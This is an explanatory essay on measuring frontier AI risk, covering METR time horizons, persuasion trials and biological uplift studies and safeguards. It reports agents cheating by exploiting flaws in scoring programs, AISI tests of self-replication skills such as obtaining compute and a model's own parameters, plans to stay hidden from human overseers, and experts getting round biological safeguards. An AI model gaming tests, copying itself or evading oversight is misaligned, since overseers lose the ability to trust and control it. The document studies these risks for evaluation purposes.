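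The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The lower end of such an interval is more informative than the upper end, because there are plenty of shorter tasks for confirming what the model can do but very few long enough to establish its limits.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as about four hours. If the usual four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons held, the 50% horizon would be between 16 and 24 hours, within the unreliable range. The chart therefore could not have revealed a change of pace in mid-2026, because a model with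 a 20-hour horizon would have been hard to tell apart from one with a 60-hour horizon.

Cheating makes the number even less certain. An agent might pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches its runs for signs of this, and several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a result. Reviewers still have to decide how to score the runs with cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if reviewers discard the three runs with cheating. In June 2026 METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating.

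In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The series has gaps because an evaluation takes at least a week or two and METR does not test every important model. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the chart rests on a flawed premise. He praises the care that went into the tasks and the technical report, but objects to measuring difficulty by human time and to using a 50% success rate as the mark of what a model can do. He also criticises people who extrapolated from the chart to claims about intellectual work in general.

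Human time is an imperfect guide because a task can be long without being hard. Checking 1,000 invoices takes days, but someone who can check one can check them all. METR addresses this by requiring each task to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR also has evidence that human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success. But Fithian's result shows that human time is a poor predictor of difficulty for tasks that take between two and 30 minutes.

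The measured pace also depends on how researchers estimate the time people need for each task. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates are too low for the easier problems, because the estimates are for a programmer who already knows the code. That would make earlier models' measured horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

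METR defends its 50% success threshold by saying that higher levels of reliability are much harder to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace on its tasks, METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace.

How reliable an AI must be to cause harm depends on the type of harm. An attacker who can retry without penalty does not need high reliability, since three independent attempts with a 50% chance of success each give an 88% chance of at least one success. An agent that has to avoid detection for weeks might need to get almost every step right. METR's 50% horizon is more relevant to the attacker, and would greatly overstate the length of tasks the agent could complete undetected.

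### Test tasks are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Kwa and colleagues note that, unlike in real work, the agents do not have to deal with other agents, rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and seldom face a severe penalty for a single mistake. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. He also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group.

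METR tested part of this objection. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons across domains, though it had weaker data for many of these tests.

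Real work also depends on knowing the context. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own maintainers to solve some problems from METR's software. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task that counts as three hours on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee half an hour or less.

If every horizon were ten times shorter on real work than on tests, the doubling time would be the same. Models would reach each level of real-world ability 3.3 doublings later than the tests suggest, which is about 21 months with a 196-day doubling time and ten months with an 89-day one. But if the gap between tests and real work is widening, the test results overstate the rate of progress as well as the level.

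Naam argues in November 2026 that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is widening. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work with AI, he finds that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR's use of people who lack context explains part of the difference in level, but Naam considers the gap too large to be explained by that alone.

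OpenAI reports faster improvement in its own agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

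Both accounts could be right. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two length bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because each curve rests on two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks and only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. METR's defence of the 50% bar depends on the two horizons growing together, which may not happen in real work. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers might give harder work to better agents.

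METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers abilities useful for AI research and development. In it, METR tries to address both the shortage of hard tasks and the tidiness of existing ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

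One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Dangerous tasks also vary in how easily their results can be checked. A program can quickly confirm that an attack on software worked, but it is harder to check whether a long plan to stay hidden from human overseers is good. Rapid growth on METR's original tasks is therefore better evidence about software attacks than about such plans.

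### Could an agent copy itself?

Time horizons measure general skill, so a long one does not show that an agent could do any particular dangerous thing. AISI has tested more directly for one danger, self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without permission. An agent would need to obtain money, computing power, and its own trained parameters, then set those parameters up on a new machine. AISI tests component skills like these separately, and the best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

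AISI cautions that it tested these skills in simplified conditions, and that success there does not mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. In a real attempt, the agent would have to carry out the steps in sequence while its developer's security staff and the companies renting out computers tried to stop it. If there were four steps and the agent had to succeed at each on the first try, a 5% success rate per step would give it about a one in 160,000 chance of completing the sequence. At 60% per step, the chance would be about one in eight. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a single step the agent could not do would stop it, however good it became at the others.

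## From April 2025: persuasion, dropped by one framework and added to another

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added it to its own safety framework that September, under the name "harmful manipulation".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way to cause severe harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not explain which ones it failed. It added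 that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI now relies on rules about how people use its products. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations into covert influence operations, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that the models do not yet fully follow it. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, but its framework no longer requires it to test how persuasive a new model is before release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

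Google DeepMind's new critical capability level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company said it added the level because early research pointed to manipulation as one of the areas where future models are most likely to pose severe risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind kept the level in its April 2026 framework, but did not add a lower tracked level for manipulation, as it did for weapons and AI research.

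The two companies are partly using different definitions of harm. Swinging an election might cause no deaths or measurable economic losses, so it could fall outside OpenAI's definition however persuasive the model was.

### How researchers measure persuasion

A program can check whether an agent broke into a server, but measuring persuasion requires people. Researchers usually run a randomised trial. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, are randomly assigned to a persuader or to a control group that nobody tries to persuade, and then rate the statement again.

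effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the averages are 54 and 46, the effect is eight percentage points. Everyone may have moved by eight points, or a fifth may have moved by 40 and the rest not at all. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people reconsider when asked twice. In some trials, the control group chats with an AI about a neutral subject, so that the measured effect excludes any effect of chatting itself.

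Researchers can survey the participants again weeks later to see whether the change lasted. They can also measure behaviour, such as how much money people donate. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both attitudes and behaviour, and compares a group that has no AI with participants whom an AI tries to steer. It describes its manipulation level as "exploratory".

### Bigger models and better persuaders

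Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, and showed them to some of the 25,982 American adults in the trial. A model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), moved opinion by 5.8 points. For a model with N billion parameters, the fitted trend was

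effect ≈ 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9).

Each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points. Going from 40 billion parameters to 400 billion gave the same gain as going from four billion to 40 billion, but cost far more. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did both perfectly, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected little further gain from size in single messages. However, they had not trained any model to persuade, and noted that doing so might raise the limit on how persuasive models could be.

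Models have more room to become persuasive in conversation than in written messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A written message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. A smaller experiment, Argyle (2025), had found that interaction added little.

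The 2025 study compared several ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more training computation | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
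| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to have used about the same amount of training computation and to differ in their post-training, which includes fine-tuning. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation, getting the same 3.5-point gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation. The early compute-based re-testing rules could easily have missed the gain between the two versions.

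The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. With this method, a model with only eight billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model without using a leading company's model or getting past its safeguards.

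Most of the successful methods made the models give more checkable claims, but also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a side effect of making so many claims.

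### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The skilled people included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to debate, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

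| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

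AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is strong evidence that AI won by giving people more information faster, at least in text. Humans might do better in person.

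In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. A control group talked to an AI about something else. Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about seven. Giving away a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but a vote or a large donation might be much harder to influence.

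### Is persuasion speeding up?

These results look like rapid progress. In 2024 no model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by researchers, but by 2026 AI was beating world champions. The average model moved opinion by 5.8 points in the 2024 study, the most persuasive standard model by 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and AI by about 13.9 points in the first two experiments of the 2026 study.

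The trials changed along with the models. The first used short messages and American participants, while the later ones used conversations and British participants. In 2026 the researchers also told every model arguing about politics to use information, an instruction that had added 2.3 points in the earlier study. These differences could explain much of the apparent growth.

The human opponents changed too. In 2024, people and models wrote messages of similar length, and the best models did about as well as the people. In 2026, AI tied with the coached debaters when message lengths were similar. The debaters were probably tougher opponents than the researchers in 2024, so AI may have improved, but nobody had tested the earlier models against debaters in the same way. Beating a champion shows how persuasive AI is now, but not when it overtook champions or how quickly its lead is growing.

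The estimated gain from scale does not suggest acceleration. If training computation grew fivefold a year, a gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase would raise persuasion at a constant rate of about 1.1 points a year. A speed-up would have to come from something else, such as better post-training. The post-training gain between the two versions of GPT-4o was large, but it came from a single comparison.

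The scale also limits how far opinions can move, which could by itself make progress appear to slow down. Someone who starts at 40 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 60 points, so an effect of 15 points can double only twice. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people initially relatively opposed to the statement and 3.7 among those initially relatively favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to move.

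Trials are also too slow to give much warning. The 2026 experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and the researchers did not survey participants again until September. A trial on that timetable would detect a change as fast as the recent one in cyber-offence only long after it happened. The existing studies cannot show whether persuasion is accelerating.

### A trial that could detect a change of pace

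To find out, researchers would have to repeat a trial every six months or so, keeping the issues, recruitment method, conversation length and control task the same. Each round would test the newest models alongside the same open-weight model, which no company could alter or withdraw.

The old model is needed as a baseline because people's responses to chatbots change over time. Suppose it moves opinion by 10 points in the first round but only 8 in the second, because participants have become warier of chatbots. If the newest model scores 12 both times, its raw score stays the same, but its lead over the old model doubles from 2 points to 4.

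Each round should also test models with both a fixed instruction and the best persuasion methods available at the time. In the 2025 study, combining the best methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Without the fixed instruction, researchers who got better at prompting between rounds could mistake their own progress for the models'.

The trial would have to be large. Call three successive models A, B and C, and suppose that researchers test them side by side. The change of pace is the second gain minus the first:

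(C − B) − (B − A) = C − 2B + A.

If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting ratings, researchers would need about 6,300 people per model to detect a one-point difference between two models, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a one-point difference between two successive gains would take three times as many people per model, about 18,800, or about 56,000 across the three models. That is fewer than took part in the 2025 study but a lot to recruit twice a year. Detecting a three-point change would take only about 2,100 per model, so a smaller trial could detect a large jump. Estimating a breakpoint, the date at which the trend changed slope, would take many more rounds.

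Researchers should also contact participants again a month later and offer some of them a real choice, such as whether to donate. Immediate opinion change might accelerate even if lasting change does not.

### Would more persuasive AI cause large-scale harm?

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 political experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

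The number of people reached may matter even more. The effect on public opinion is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect per person. If a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to have a conversation that moved them by 14 points, average opinion would shift by 0.28 points. If 14% of that effect lasted, the shift months later would be about 0.04 points. If half of voters used a chatbot that moved them by one point, the immediate shift would be 0.5 points. Participants in these trials were paid to talk, typically for 14 minutes in the political experiments of 2026. Few voters may choose to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

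But people already talk to chatbots for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions do so each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI for two-way conversations. AI removes the need to hire a person for each conversation. Companies that build popular models could also gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for. People may not notice when an AI misleads them, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

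Persuasive AI could also help a small charity compete with richer rivals, or leave voters better informed if its claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the net effect depends on what AI replaces, since much political advocacy is already misleading.

The fading effects support OpenAI's decision to some extent, because a harm that wears off is easier to remedy. But an election result stands even if voters change their minds afterwards, and a scammer needs to persuade someone only once. OpenAI's investigations can find people only after they have started misusing its models. Regular trials could show that models were becoming more persuasive before anyone used them on a large scale. That is a good reason to keep testing, even if persuasion does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

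## From May 2025: biological research assistance and precautionary thresholds

As with persuasion, the best way to test an AI's danger in biology is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. A model can know a lot of virology and still pose little danger if it doesn't help anyone produce a pathogen they couldn't have produced anyway. But a laboratory trial of uplift takes months, so developers mostly used quicker tests that compared models with human experts. As long as models scored below the experts, developers could argue that the models added little danger. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make that argument with confidence, and it introduced stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that its new model was dangerous. OpenAI did the same in July.

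### How testers measure biological skill

The simplest tests are sets of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them, a skill virologists learn mostly by doing experiments. SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. The images in many of the questions do not explain the experts' low scores, because *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts their accuracy on the text-only questions at 21.1%.

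Other tests ask a model to do a task, such as writing a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), which testers check for missing essential steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets agents tasks that combine biology with software, and reports that leading models match or exceed experts. In a real laboratory, one OpenAI model also wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. Such robots could replace some of the manual skills a novice lacks, but the novice would need access to one.

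In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from a model, often a version that its developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports red-teaming by seven experts, who rated the agent's success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would help people with laboratory experience most. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. Red-teaming can expose problems that prewritten test questions miss, but its results are hard to compare between models because they depend on the experts' judgement.

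The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows when models overtook people with PhDs or equivalent experience on the institute's own tests.

| Test | Experts' score | First model above the experts | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | early 2024 | up to 60% higher than experts |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | 44% | mid-2024 | almost 90% higher than experts |
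| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | mid-2025 | higher than experts |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so 60% higher than the biologists' 38% is a score of about 61%. In 2022, models scored 40% lower than the biologists, which is a score of about 23%.

In late 2024, models first wrote protocols that AISI judged feasible, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. AISI also asked people without scientific training to write protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

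### Acting because nobody could rule out danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of protection called AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, is meant to stop people from using a model to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the model. The policy required these protections when a model reached a capability threshold, or when Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below it.

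When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but thought that near-future models might, given the pace of progress. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing at that point. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the biological tests it then gave Claude Opus 4, including expert red-teaming and trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon. In a later account of the decision, Anthropic said better results on its tests meant that it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift for people with basic scientific training.

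The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. A model's parameters take up so much storage that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

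Two months later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user, as "High" in biology. OpenAI's framework gives this rating to a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the rating even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions with images, the agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty protocols, it did better than earlier models but fell short of the median expert's 42%. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, and the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.

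None of these results was a dramatic jump. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level, and that several small improvements could together take a model over it. This reasoning is sound. If each of eight successive models raises a capability by 10%, the capability more than doubles, but a tester who compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a step large enough to act on.

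Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included training the agent to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, again as a precaution.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 use two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, says that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under a new version of its policy, adopted in February 2026. *Section 2*, the same website's summary of the model's tests, says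 that the new version puts less weight on ruling a threshold in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk.

In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, as CB-1 and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

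Anthropic had recently reworded the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* says that the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could make an expert team much faster without being able to replace its best scientist. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5 are compatible with this possibility.

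Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, noted that the decision depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of dated from May 2026. If few automated tests are still hard enough, Anthropic has to find qualified experts each time it releases a stronger model.

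### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence about novices comes from Active Site, a non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

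Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose. Their five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a standard laboratory virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

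Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference (P = 0.759). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate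 hindrance to a substantial benefit, but probably rule out a fivefold or tenfold effect. The AI group also got further on average, and had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

These results differ sharply from those of computer-based tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. UK AI Security Institute researchers report internal studies in which novices completed hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells, the only task that enough people completed to check for one.

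One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skills that are hard to write down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and chat records, suggests that bad advice also mattered. It examined the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces on a computer and then assemble them by hand.

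Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Many had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, there would have been 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

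Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. But better advice from a model is only indirect evidence of uplift, and a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models would be needed to confirm it.

### Why a change of pace is hard to see in biology

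Biology has no open-ended scale like the time horizon, only tests that saturate. Experts scored 44% on AISI's troubleshooting questions, so a model can score at most 127% higher than they did. The best models in 2025 already scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts. If progress in biology had sped up the following year, this test could not have shown much of the acceleration.

A test can also stop being useful for safety decisions long before models answer every question correctly. Once even the lowest-scoring models beat the experts, the test can no longer support the argument that a model is harmless because it knows less than a specialist. Every later model fails the same check, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Thresholds based on an inability to rule out danger share this weakness. They can provide a valuable first warning, but they do not measure how fast the danger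 grows afterward.

The dates on which models overtook experts do not show the pace of progress either. Models passed experts on written questions about a year before they passed them on images, but the two tests measure different skills and compare models with different people. CB-1 and CB-2 cannot serve as a scale because Anthropic defines them in words rather than numbers.

Repeated laboratory trials would measure what matters, but they are slow and imprecise. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the Active Site trial notes that companies launched four new frontier models during it. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and about ten months after the release of o3, one of the models tested, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already available by then.

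The post recommends running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, less than some written benchmarks, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Staffing was the harder problem, because the trial took four people more than a year.

Even a regular series of trials would detect only large changes if each were as imprecise as the first. If we treat the credible interval as an ordinary margin of error, the effect in a second trial would have to be about 2.4 times as large as in the first, or roughly a 3.5-fold uplift, to show that uplift had risen. To show acceleration, the proportional rise between the second and third trials would have to be about 4.7 times as large as the rise between the first and second. Larger trials, easier tasks that more people can finish, or partial credit for intermediate steps, which Hong and colleagues gave,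 would make smaller changes detectable.

### Was it right to act without proof?

Sceptics say written tests exaggerate the practical danger. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence and that successful biological attacks are very rare. Few people want to carry one out, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Even an attacker with a good plan would face the practical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

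For novices using mid-2025 models, the Active Site trial supports the sceptics. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. According to METR's post, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. Even a large uplift in the laboratory might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

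But the trial does not show that laboratory work is a lasting barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people often confuse basic laboratory skills, which a novice can learn in days or weeks, with expert judgement, which takes years. Their organisation, SecureBio, works to reduce biological risks, so it has a stake in the argument. The trial partly fits their view, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI. Most people in both groups failed the other two core tasks. It matters a lot how much of that difficulty came from bad advice and how much from a lack of skill, because models can get better at giving advice within months.

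Timing is the best reason to act on precaution, and it illustrates the evidence dilemma. Anthropic activated its safeguards nine months before Active Site published its trial results. If Anthropic had waited for the trial and it had found a large uplift, Claude Opus 4 would have been available for those nine months without the stronger protection, and the company would then have needed months more to build its classifiers.

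The safeguards also improved as developers gained experience. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute got around the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, but the earlier one took ten minutes and the later one took more than seven hours.

Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, which could slow down useful research, and that they need some extra computation. But a company can loosen a filter if later evidence is reassuring, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Weak evidence is enough to justify a safeguard that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, but it would be a much poorer reason to stop developing a model or to keep biologists from using it.

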